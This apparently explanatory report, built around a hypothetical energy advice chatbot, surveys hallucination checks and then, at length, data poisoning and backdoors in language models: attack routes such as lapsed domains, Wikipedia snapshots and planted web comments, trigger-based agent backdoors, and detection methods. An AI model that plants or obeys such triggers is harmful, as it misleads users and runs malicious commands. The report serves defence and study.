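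Huang and colleagues also found that semantic entropy scored 0.78 on models before post-training and 0.51 afterward, which is close to chance. Post-training can't be the whole explanation, because the models that scored 0.790 in the original study had also been post-trained. The original study sampled answers with more randomness, which may have exposed more disagreement among them. Anyone using the method should therefore test it on their own model and settings rather than rely on a published score.

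*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) suggests also checking the probability the model gave to the tokens it produced. This could in principle catch a repeated answer that the model was never sure of, but not errors to which it gave a probability of 95% or more. Asking a second company's model is more useful. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) found that this also helps in programming, where other models often don't make the mistakes that one model repeats.

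### Checking claims against sources

To catch a stable falsehood, the system needs evidence from outside the model. It can split a draft answer into claims, look for a passage that supports each one, and rewrite or delete the claims that have no support. Each claim requires searches and further model calls, so checking a long answer can take many times as much computation as writing it.

Asking the model to check its own draft takes fewer resources but is much less effective. In Chain-of-Verification, the model writes questions about its draft and answers them separately, which stops it from copying the draft's wording. As Huang points out, the model still draws on the same memory. A model that has learned the wrong closing date is likely to confirm it. Huang and colleagues also found that repeated self-correction turned some right answers into wrong ones.

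Editing can also change a draft's meaning. Huang compares two systems that revised the same drafts using the same retrieved evidence. EFEC raised the share of supported content by 12.9 points but kept the original meaning in only 16% of cases, while RARR raised it by 8.0 points and kept the meaning in 90%. An evaluator who measured only support would have chosen EFEC despite its changes to the meaning.

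It also helps to record why a claim failed. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), which traces errors through research agents, separates sentences that the underlying material doesn't support from supported sentences that lack the right citation. Unsupported sentences need a correction, while the others only need a link.

The procedure tests only whether a source supports a claim, so a falsehood from an outdated or planted page can still pass. The service can reduce this risk by checking claims about grants only against the official scheme pages, but then it cannot confirm anything those pages leave out.

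### Passing questions to a person

Answers that the automatic checks flag can go to an adviser. The adviser's time is usually the most expensive part of the system, so it matters how many of the flagged answers are wrong. In Şenol's test, the method would have referred about 100 of the 817 questions per model, and the model would have got only about 31 of those wrong. About 73 other wrong answers per model would have gone straight to the user because the model had rated its knowledge highly.

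A stricter threshold sends more questions to the adviser and can leave the system answering almost none. At the 85% threshold, the confidence filter that Terven and colleagues tested let through 2 of 2,000 trivia answers. Both were right, but a system that answers so few questions is of little use. At the same threshold, the selector answered 20.9% of the questions, and 11.3% of those answers were wrong.

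Withholding only part of an answer loses less useful information than refusing to answer at all. If the official page describes who can apply for a grant but omits the closing date, the system can explain the eligibility rules and refer the user elsewhere only for the date. Some methods do this automatically by scoring each claim in a draft and dropping the doubtful ones, using a threshold set on earlier examples. According to Huang, such methods can guarantee an average error rate if new questions resemble those examples, but they cannot guarantee that any single answer is correct, and the remaining text may be too vague to help.

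If the service refers only answers flagged as uncertain to its advisers, they will never see the errors that the system repeats with confidence. To find those errors, the service has to give advisers a random sample of the answers that passed every check and have them look up the facts independently.

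## How poisoned data enters training and what it does

When the energy advice service's model gives the same wrong answer on every try, someone may have planted that answer in its training data. An attacker can do this without access to the developer's computers by tampering with the data before the developer obtains it, whether it is text from public websites, examples written by paid contributors or datasets made by others.

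### What an attacker can aim for

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) compared four kinds of attack. They pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then trained each model to be a chat assistant, using only clean data, and measured how much of the attack's effect remained.

| Attacker's aim | What the model does | Trigger needed? | After clean post-training |
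|---|---|---|---|
| False or biased beliefs | Favors a chosen product or repeats a chosen falsehood | No | Bias remained |
| Degraded output | Produces gibberish | Yes | Remained, in up to 100% of replies |
| Leaking | Repeats private text from its prompt | Yes | Remained, more strongly in larger models |
| Unsafe answers | Complies with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable effect |

A planted belief affects everyone who asks about the subject. The poisoned text in this experiment favored one product in each of 50 comparisons, such as HP against Epson printers, and gave the wrong answer in 50 factual comparisons, such as whether the Yangtze is longer than the Nile. If a heat pump maker did this for its own brand, every homeowner who asked which pump to buy could get a biased answer that looked like an ordinary recommendation.

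Attacks that need a trigger are called backdoors, and they are harder to notice. Without the trigger, the models that had learned to produce gibberish wrote as well as unpoisoned ones. The trigger itself can also look ordinary. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) lists specific words, whole sentences and writing styles among the triggers researchers have used.

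Zhang and colleagues suggest that a publisher could put the trigger for gibberish on its own web pages to stop chatbots from using them. TechRadar's *Anti-AI activists want to corrupt the data models learn from* describes a movement that hopes to do more general damage by making ChatGPT and Gemini useless.

The failure of the attack on safety is only partly reassuring. The trigger did change the poisoned models' responses, but these were often incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models had too little pretraining to learn the behavior properly.

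### Where an attacker can get in

Early research on poisoning mostly assumed that an attacker could alter the training data and studied the effects. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines whether an outsider could alter the data and describes two ways to do it.

Researchers showed that an attacker could poison training data by buying lapsed web addresses that appear in published lists of links. At 2023 prices, controlling 0.01% of the images in either of two large collections would have cost $60. The researchers bought some addresses from ten such collections, set them to return only error messages, and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. In a private copy of one collection, replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, made a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time.

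The second weakness was in Wikipedia. Developers train on copies of the encyclopedia that Wikipedia makes on a regular schedule. If a page contains a false edit when Wikipedia copies it, the edit stays in the copy even if a volunteer removes it from the site minutes later.

Carlini and colleagues warned the people responsible for the data, and six of the ten image collections adopted digital fingerprints that reveal whether a file has changed. But three collections released after the first version of the paper had no fingerprints. The researchers also proposed that Wikipedia copy its pages in random order or hold back recent edits.

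Attackers can also tamper with data used after pretraining. Zhang and colleagues consider this more powerful than poisoning pretraining data but less practical for an outsider, because companies often check the smaller post-training datasets by hand. An organization that adapts an open model may have less protection. In the Microsoft report *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that downloaded datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can carry poison that makes a coding agent run malicious code.

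An attack that takes effect quickly has probably bypassed training. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who posted invented claims about a hot-dog-eating contest and found leading chatbots repeating them within 24 hours. That is much too soon for a newly trained model to be in use, so the chatbots almost certainly fetched the page when answering, rather than learning the claims in training as the article's title implies.

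### The 250-document experiment

Researchers used to describe the amount of poison as a percentage of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the number of poisoned documents mattered more. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter. The largest was therefore trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Including repeats and extra runs on half or double the usual amount of text, they trained 72 models.

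The poisoned documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. To test this, the researchers asked each model to continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity (a measure of unpredictability) of the resulting text. The text was noticeably worse when perplexity rose by 50 or more.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at all four model sizes, and the trigger then raised perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

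The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in tests of other behaviors. In one, a model with 6.9 billion parameters learned to switch from English to German. In another, the researchers poisoned post-training data so that a Llama model would comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

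The study used simple triggers and responses. Anthropic, which helped run it, describes the behaviors in the main experiment as low-stakes and says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behavior. Today's leading models are much larger than 13 billion parameters. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive realistic post-training. They did find that more pretraining on clean text gradually weakened the language switch.

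*Gaperon* (2025) describes English and French models whose developers deliberately planted harmless backdoor triggers in the pretraining data. Each trigger consists of three Latin words and is meant to switch the model from English to French or German. The developers planted them so that other researchers could test ways of detecting poisoning, not to find the smallest number of documents needed to create a backdoor.

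### Why the number matters more than the percentage

If 250 poisoned documents are enough at every model size, the attacker's work stays the same as the training set grows, while the developer has more text to search. If an attack instead needed a fixed share of the training data, larger models would be safer, because few attackers could place enough text. At 0.1%, the share Zhang and colleagues used in their main experiments, an attacker would need 260 million tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model, or about 155,000 documents of the average length in Souly and colleagues' study. For a model trained on 11 trillion tokens, the attacker would need about 6.5 million documents.

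Filtering is also harder when an attack needs only a fixed number of poisoned documents. A filter that catches 99% of them still lets 250 through if 25,000 reach it.

Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the extra clean text. The trigger's rarity probably helps too, because ordinary documents hardly ever contain it, so training on clean text does little to change the model's response to it.

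Damage to a model's overall quality depends on the percentage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a controlled share of the pretraining tokens and measured perplexity on clean text. Compared with a matching unpoisoned model, the relative increase in perplexity, Δ, was approximately

Δ ≈ Cε<sup>a</sup>

where ε is the poisoned share, and C and a are numbers fitted to the results. If a were 1, a tenth of the poison would do a tenth of the damage. If a were 2, it would do a hundredth. In both cases, 250 documents among many millions would have almost no effect on overall quality. Activists who want to make a chatbot useless therefore need to corrupt far more of its data than someone who wants to plant a backdoor.

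By a simple argument, a should be 2. Training on clean data brings a model close to the settings with the lowest error. Near that minimum, the error curves upward like the bottom of a bowl, so a small move away raises the error in proportion to the square of the distance. If poison moves the model by a distance proportional to ε, the damage is proportional to ε<sup>2</sup>.

But the measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training time. Halder and colleagues prove that fractional exponents can arise in a simplified model in which rare examples carry much of the useful information. This may explain the results in real language models, but that is still a hypothesis.

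### Whether planted comments survive

Planted text affects training only if the developer's crawler collects it and the filters keep it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how likely this is for comments posted under other people's web pages. They took pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies much of the text for pretraining, and replaced existing comments in these copies with their own, so they posted nothing on real sites. They then processed the pages with the tools used for Dolma 3, an open training collection.

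| Stage | Share that gets through |
|---|---|
| The page carries comments | 3.4% of crawled pages |
| The comment survives when software extracts the page's text | 71.9% |
| The page passes the filters | 5.5% |

Multiplying the three gives the share of crawled pages on which a planted comment could reach the training data:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The filters removed most of the pages with planted comments, letting through 5.5%. Rules on features such as length and repetition let through 28.8%, a check for English let through 40.4% of those, and a quality filter let through 47.1% of the pages that were left. But these filters evaluate whole pages and do not check for planted comments. When the same pages had their original comments, the share that passed was not much higher, at 7.2%.

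Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, so Graf and colleagues conclude that comments could affect more data than Wikipedia contributes. The comparison is rough because the 0.13% for comments is a share of crawled pages before filtering, while Wikipedia's share is of documents in a training collection. To reach the full 0.13%, an attacker would have to get a comment onto every page that carries comments. Some sites would block such comments, and other developers may use stricter filters.

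At this rate, an attacker would have to try to plant comments on about 190,000 crawled pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the training set. Graf and colleagues think this could be done with automated posting. However, the documents in the 250-document experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, while the planted comments averaged about 38 words, so 250 comments might not be enough.

Whether a planted comment survives also depends on what it says. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before they train on it. In the experiment, rewriting removed gibberish but kept about two-thirds of the planted claims that favored one company over another. These claims were written in normal English, which makes them hard to distinguish from honest opinions. Planted advertisements failed completely because their text did not appear in the crawled pages.

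### How much later training removes

Graf and colleagues then trained models on text that promoted Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. They measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to a statement favoring the promoted company than to the same statement with the names swapped. Unpoisoned pretrained models did so 52% to 55% of the time. The table shows the increase in this rate when 0.1% of the pretraining tokens were poisoned.

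| Model size (parameters) | Increase after pretraining | Increase after clean post-training | Share of the effect retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 points | 5.6 points | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 points | 4.9 points | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 points | 0.9 points | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 points | 2.6 points | 14% |

After post-training, which was not designed to remove poison, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the two largest kept less than 15%. Each pair of companies had only 20 test comparisons, so the increases that remained in the two largest models may be due to chance.

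Even much smaller amounts of poison affected the pretrained models. When 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned, the preference rose by 3.0 points in the smallest model and 11.2 in the largest. The largest had trained on 20 times as much text, so it had seen 20 times as many poisoned tokens. This fits the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters, though larger models may also learn more from each one.

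Zhang and colleagues had found that planted beliefs lasted through post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The two studies used different post-training data, which may be why their results differ. A developer therefore cannot count on ordinary post-training to remove a planted preference.

### Poisoned agents

An agent that runs commands on a computer can do more harm than a chatbot with a biased opinion about cars. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of three sizes on data that was 0.1% poison. The poison was designed to make an agent issue a harmful command when it met a trigger. The researchers then turned the models into agents using only clean data, in several stages that ended with reinforcement learning on computer tasks.

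| Model size (parameters) | Trigger that can occur naturally in a request | Rare trigger that the attacker must insert |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These results are for the more effective of two poison designs, after all the clean training. Hu and colleagues gave the agent each request 32 times and counted the attack as successful if the harmful command appeared at least once. The 92.7% figure could therefore mean that as few as about 8% of individual tries produced the command. They chose this measure because a widely used agent would encounter the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success.

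Ordinary tests did not reveal the problem. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned one. Without a trigger, the agents issued the harmful command in at most 0.06% of tries. Testing for the behavior right after pretraining would also have been misleading, because it was rare until the models had learned the format agents work in.

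Reducing the number of poisoned documents to 2,500, or 0.0005% of the data, greatly weakened the attack. The largest agent still issued the command at least once for 1.4% of requests containing the rare trigger, but this result comes from a single training run.

Larger models kept more of the planted behavior in this study but less of the planted preference in Graf and colleagues' study. This may be because post-training includes many examples of balanced answers but none that contradict a hidden rule about a trigger. Neither study tested a model with more than 4 billion parameters, so it is uncertain which pattern would apply to the largest commercial systems.

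### What has been found outside the laboratory

In all these experiments, the researchers did the poisoning. Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that somebody had already used lapsed web addresses to poison image collections. In one collection, they found a single address that returned different pictures under a new owner, who was only showing advertisements. They checked several thousand sites from a larger collection and found nothing malicious. Their search covered images but not text, and their data ended in 2022.

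The well-documented cases of poisoning outside the laboratory, such as Microsoft's Tay and Gmail's spam filter, involved systems that learned from the messages people sent them. There is much less evidence that anyone has poisoned the pretraining of a deployed language model. On the AI security site 0DIN, Figueroa describes what he calls a real-world case, in which the effects of manipulated training data took months to appear.

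Some deployed models could be poisoned even though no cases have been confirmed, since outsiders usually can't search the training data. But a real attacker faces obstacles that most of the experiments left out, such as having to get text into the training set without knowing how the developer will filter it. Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favors the defender, because the attacker has to choose the poison first and the developer can then inspect the data and the finished model.

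## Screening training data and testing models for poisoning

Suppose the energy advice service decides to adapt an open model to its own work. It has 50,000 example questions and answers, some from its advisers, some from volunteers and most from a dataset it downloaded. It can look for poison both before and after training:

| Step | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Record where each file came from and fix its hash | A file that someone changes or swaps later | Poison already in the file |
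| Limit who can contribute, and how much | Large numbers of examples from strangers | A trusted contributor who is dishonest or has been hacked |
| Filter the text and remove duplicates | Gibberish, odd phrases, repeated copies | Fluent text with varied wording |
| Look for statistical outliers | Examples that share a strong, unusual feature | Poison with no such feature |
| Train, saving copies of the model along the way | The point at which a known fault appeared | Faults nobody tests for |
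| Test the finished model | Faults that the test questions set off | Behavior behind an unknown trigger |
| Keep the data and the means to retrain | Nothing, but it makes repair possible | |

A hash is a digital fingerprint of a file, which lets the service confirm that the dataset it trains on is the one it inspected. But if the dataset was poisoned before anyone calculated the hash, the hash will still match, so this check won't detect the poisoning.

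Provenance records should cover more than the file's origin. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, recommend that developers of medical models also document how they selected and filtered the data. They recommend the same documentation for an open model that a hospital adapts, along with a record of every modification since its release. If an example turns out to be false, the service can use these records to work out whose examples to remove, but the records can't show whether an example is false in the first place.

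Limits on how many examples each volunteer can contribute matter because a small number of poisoned examples can do damage. Goh and colleagues cite an experiment in which 100 poisoned examples in post-training were enough to bias a model's output when a trigger phrase was present. If each volunteer could submit only 20 examples, an attacker would need five accounts to submit 100.

Filters work well against crude poisoning. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026) tested two on a dataset in which the poisoned examples contained the odd word "BadMagick". A filter that looked for unusual word frequencies caught every poisoned example and flagged no clean ones. A language model judge also caught every poisoned example, but flagged 6% of the clean ones.

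### Finding outliers with spectral signatures

A developer who doesn't know what the poison looks like can search for examples that differ from the rest in a consistent way. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) introduced a way to do this for image classifiers. In one of the paper's attacks, pictures of airplanes carried a small gray mark and the label "bird", so that the classifier would learn to call any marked airplane a bird.

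The defender first trains a network on the suspect data. For each example, the defender then records the activity in one of the network's later layers as a vector, or list of numbers. Next, the defender takes all the examples with the same label, calculates their average vector and finds the direction in which the vectors spread out most around it. Each example's score is

score<sub>i</sub> = ((r<sub>i</sub> − r̄) · v)<sup>2</sup>

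where r<sub>i</sub> is the example's vector, r̄ is the average and v is the direction of greatest spread. The defender removes the examples with the highest scores and trains a new network from scratch. Tran and colleagues remove 1.5 times as many examples as the largest number they think could be poisoned, so the method always discards some good data.

To see why the direction of greatest spread points toward the poisoned examples, suppose 1,000 examples are labeled "bird". The 950 clean ones have a variance of 1 in every direction. The 50 poisoned ones have the same variance, but their average lies 12 units from the clean average. Along the line between the two averages, the variance of the whole set is 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 12<sup>2</sup>, or about 7.8. In every direction perpendicular to that line, it is still 1. The poisoned examples score about 131 on average and the clean ones about 1.4.

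With one poisoned example in 1,000, the variance along that line would be only 1.14. Real data vary more in some directions than others, so a difference this small could easily go unnoticed. Tran and colleagues prove that the method works if the squared distance between the two averages is at least 6σ<sup>2</sup>/ε, where ε is the poisoned share and σ<sup>2</sup> is the largest variance within either group. The proof therefore requires a distance of about 11σ when 5% of the examples are poisoned and about 24σ when 1% are. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), attacks on models that process code succeeded every time with 1% of the examples poisoned. The method can work at shorter distances, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

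On a standard collection with 5,000 images per label, 250 poisoned images made a network misclassify more than 90% of the test images that carried the mark. After the defender removed the outliers and retrained the network, its error rate on marked images was within 1% of that of a network trained on clean data. The method failed when applied directly to the pixels. It seems to need a trained network because the network learns to amplify the mark, which is a reliable clue to the label the attacker chose.

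Natural-looking text can evade this method. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) explains that spectral signatures depend on a trigger that gives the poisoned examples a consistent shared feature, which natural-looking text need not contain. For example, a heat pump maker could plant praise for its brand in hundreds of differently worded answers. Their vectors might point in many directions and overlap with those of honest praise. The examples used to train a chatbot also have no labels like "bird" to group them by, so the greatest spread may reflect differences in subject or length. Removing the extremes would then delete unusual but honest answers and leave the poisoned ones in place.

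### Phantom Transfer

Draganov and colleagues designed an attack that leaves almost nothing for a filter to find. They instructed one model, the teacher, to love a chosen target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, and to answer ordinary requests concisely. They then discarded every answer that mentioned the target or detectably favored it. The remaining answers looked like a dataset for teaching brevity. For example, when asked to explain what an API is, the teacher wrote "A software intermediary."

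Other models trained on these answers still acquired the preference. The researchers measured it by asking each model 50 versions of a question that suited the target, such as what its favorite leader or country was. Models trained on clean answers almost never named the target.

They tested eleven defenses, including a baseline that randomly removed 10% of the data. Some were stronger than any real defender could expect to have. For example, one judge received a full description of the attack, including its target. Another defense had a different model reword every answer. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target after some of these defenses were applied.

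| Defense | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| Judge that knew the attack | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Classifier trained on real poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |
| Rewording every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |

Spectral signatures did no better than random removal. The judges and word-frequency filters flagged less than 6% of the poisoned examples, about the same as the share of clean examples they flagged by mistake. Draganov and colleagues call the effect of rewording marginal, which seems too harsh, since rewording cut the Reagan result from 78% to 24%. But it failed completely for the United Kingdom, and a defender would not know in advance whether it would work.

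It is still unclear how the preference passes from one model to another. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn similar associations between subtle wording choices and particular subjects. The preference transferred more strongly when requests were open-ended, which allows the teacher model's wording to vary more.

For this attack to work, an attacker would have to supply much of the training set, unlike the backdoors that need only about 250 documents at any model size. In the main experiments, every example came from the poisoned teacher. When the researchers mixed in clean examples, success depended on the poisoned share, so 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. The unknown author of the energy advice service's downloaded dataset could supply a large enough share. Finding out who produced that dataset, and with which model, would protect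 the service better than any filter in the table.

In the simplest case, the pro-Reagan models, an automated judge used direct questions, such as what the model's favorite thing was, to test the finished models. It found something wrong in every evaluation of them, but also in 30% of evaluations of an unpoisoned model. Direct questions were much less effective at exposing a later version that the researchers made to favor Catholicism only when the prompt mentioned Reagan.

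### Medical errors that benchmarks missed

Developers usually test a finished model on standard benchmarks, but these can miss poisoning even when it needs no trigger. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, inserted false medical text into The Pile, a popular training collection. Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens made the resulting models more likely to repeat medical errors, but they did as well as models trained on clean data when tested on the benchmarks commonly used for medical models.

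According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, that 0.001% was one million tokens out of 100 billion. The attack used 2,000 false articles about vaccines, and harmful content rose by 4.8%. TechSpot quotes the researchers' estimate that a similar attack on a 70-billion-parameter model trained on two trillion tokens would need 40,000 articles, which would cost under $100 to generate. This estimate assumes that the attacker must poison the same share of a larger training set, so the number of articles needed could be lower.

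Goh and colleagues argue that most medical benchmarks test recall with exam-style questions, and that poisoning is more likely to show when a model has to work through a complicated case. This is plausible, but they don't report testing it on poisoned models. The energy advice service could at least write test questions about subjects an attacker would care about, such as which brand to buy.

Alber and colleagues had more success checking what the models wrote against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between medical concepts, such as which drug treats which disease. This caught 91.9% of the harmful content. About four in five of the items it flagged were harmful, according to the figures in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. NYU Langone, the medical center where members of the team work, reports that the check runs on consumer-grade hardware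 and could also help with hallucinations.

A check like this works regardless of how the error got into the model, but only for relationships in the database. The energy advice service could compare every grant and amount in an answer with an official list, but couldn't use that list to judge whether a recommendation unfairly favored one manufacturer.

### Searching a model for its trigger

An organization that downloads a finished model may have no training data to screen. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested whether an auditor could still recover a backdoor's trigger. The auditor had the model's weights and knew which behavior to look for, but had no training data and no clean version of the model for comparison. They built about 800 poisoned models, ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters. In some, adding "pls" to a harmful request made the model comply instead of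 refusing.

They tried four methods of finding triggers. The simplest, a look-up, adds each of about 24,000 random tokens to about 150 test prompts and ranks the tokens by how often the unwanted behavior follows. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

Those results make the task look easier than it is, because the researchers put the trigger in the list of candidates. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a random sample of 24,000 would contain a given one-token trigger only 24% of the time. An auditor could test the whole vocabulary with more computation, but could not test every possible phrase.

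The other three methods build a phrase gradually, calculating how each change would affect the model's output. None of them ever found the planted trigger. They found jailbreaks instead, phrases that get around a model's safety training whether or not anyone has poisoned the model.

Jailbreaks also cause false alarms in the look-up. In one Qwen model meant to label harmful prompts as unsafe, 97% of the random tokens changed the label to safe, so the trigger's first place in the ranking meant nothing. In another test, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model this easy to manipulate is suspicious in itself, and an organization might reasonably reject it without knowing the cause.

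Another measurement helped to separate triggers from jailbreaks. It estimates how strongly the input and the model's parameters together control a behavior such as refusal, with and without the candidate token. Nearly all the planted triggers reduced this estimate to 80% of its normal value or less, while most of the jailbreaks did not. The paper gives a cutoff of 70% in its description of the method but 80% in its results, so anyone using the measurement should first test the cutoff on other models.

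Some backdoors are easier to find because they respond to more than their intended triggers. When the researchers trained a model to respond to phrases about Joe Biden, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set it off, up to 97% of the time. An auditor who tried the name of any prominent American politician might therefore have noticed the backdoor. Other models were trained to be negative about one person whenever that person came up. These had no special trigger phrase, so the look-up is of little use unless the auditor already suspects who the target is.

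### Finding a poisoned task

The energy advice service is in a better position than the auditor in *ToxScreen* because it has the open model it started from and can compare it with the version it trained. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) uses this kind of comparison to find poison that affects one task and needs no trigger. For example, one of the paper's poisoned models mentioned Guatemala in most of its short poems.

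The method compares the original and adapted models' next-token predictions on prompts for 141 tasks, such as summarizing a conversation or writing a story, and selects the three tasks on which they differ most. It then collects 90 responses from each model on each of those tasks, and reports poisoning if a word or phrase appears in at least 60% of the adapted model's responses but in none of the original's.

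The researchers tested the method on 108 versions of a Llama model, each trained on 1,000 ordinary examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. It correctly identified the poisoned task in 56 of them. Many of the failures were in models where the attack had barely worked. In 53 models, the planted content appeared in at least 60% of responses to the poisoned task, and the method identified the task correctly in 45 of these.

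It also wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models, because ordinary training had taught that model to write "make sure" repeatedly. Without the comparison with the original model's responses, the search for repeated phrases wrongly flagged 28 of the 30. The comparison can also hide poisoning. One attack made a model mention birds in its poems, and the method missed it because the original model often wrote about birds too.

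The method's main weakness is that it can miss poisoning that affects a task outside its test list. When the researchers removed the poisoned task from the list, the method classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. The service would therefore need to include the tasks its users will request, such as comparing quotes from installers. If the open model was already poisoned when the service downloaded it, both models might recommend the same brand, and comparing them would not reveal the poisoning.

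### Repairing a poisoned model

If a test reveals a problem, the service can remove the suspect examples and train again from the original open model. Retraining on 50,000 examples is affordable if the service kept its data, settings and provenance records. Pretraining a large model again costs far more, and only its developer has the data to do it. If the open model itself was poisoned, the service's best option is probably to switch to another model.

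More safety training is not a dependable substitute. Goh and colleagues cite research by Anthropic in which backdoors survived all three main techniques for making models safe. Hughes and colleagues tried deleting parts of poisoned models, on the theory that a backdoor occupies a small area. Removing half of the attention heads, one type of component, cut the success rate of attacks on refusal from about 21% to 10%, but also lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test by about a quarter. Backdoors that made models negative in tone sometimes grew stronger when the researchers deleted 90% of a model.

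### What EU law and OWASP require or recommend

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data and pretrained components. The article doesn't prescribe a particular test or a maximum error rate.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but an amendment published that July postponed them. According to National Law Review, they will now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit assessment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into products such as medical devices. Data Protection Report (2026) notes that the delay gives the EU time to publish technical standards on how providers can comply. A chatbot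 that only gives general advice about heating would probably not count as high-risk.

Many developers use the list of the ten main risks in language model applications from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance but has no legal authority. Data and model poisoning was fourth on the 2025 list and is fifth on the 2026 one. Invicti, a security company, reports that the entry now also covers the subversion of fine-tuning. A10 Networks, another security company, sets out the standard advice, which is to track where data came from and how it changed, and to verify it at every stage of development. Developers can keep these records in a machine-readable inventory of a model's components, using OWASP's CycloneDX format.

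## Poisoned web pages and stored memories

Even if the energy advice service's model was trained on clean data, someone can still plant a falsehood in its answers. The assistant may fetch a planted web page while answering a question, or save a planted claim as a note and use it weeks later. In both cases the model's parameters stay the same, so screening the training data would not reveal the falsehood.

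| | Training data | Fetched page | Stored memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until it takes effect | Months, until the developer trains and releases a model | Once search engines list the page, sometimes within a day | From the next conversation that uses the note |
| How long it lasts | The life of the model, though later training may weaken it | As long as the page is online and ranks well | Until someone deletes the note |
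| Who gets the bad answers | Anyone who asks about the subject or uses the trigger | Anyone whose question brings up the page | Usually one user |
| Effort for the attacker | Hundreds of documents or more that survive the filters | One page or comment | A link that the user clicks, or a page that the assistant reads |
| Removal | Retrain the model or switch to another | Delete or block the page | Delete the note |

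A falsehood can also move from one of these places to another. An assistant may copy a claim from a web page into its memory, where the claim stays even if the owner deletes the page. The page may also enter the training data of a later model. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* warns that the link between a claim and its source then disappears, which makes the claim much harder to check.

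### One comment, many answers

A deep-research agent runs many web searches and writes a report with citations, but a single bad page can still mislead it. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found that different questions about a subject often lead to the same few pages, and that anyone can add text to many of those pages. They put 176 questions on 11 subjects, such as antivirus software and canceling a cable contract, to three open research systems. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the systems fetched came from sites such as Reddit, YouTube and Facebook, where users write the content. One system fetched the same YouTube video for 11 different questions about products.

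For each system and subject, the researchers chose the user-written page that came up most often. They then intercepted the search results and added about 13 words recommending something fictional, such as a restaurant in Austin called Sol Azteca. They published nothing false on the real web. All three systems used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to write their reports.

| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
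|---|---|---|---|
| Search returned the altered page | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Report named the fictional item, when the page was returned | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |
| Report named the fictional item, all runs | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |

The study's headline range of 38–51% covers only the runs where the search returned the altered page. Across all runs, the range was 22–37%.

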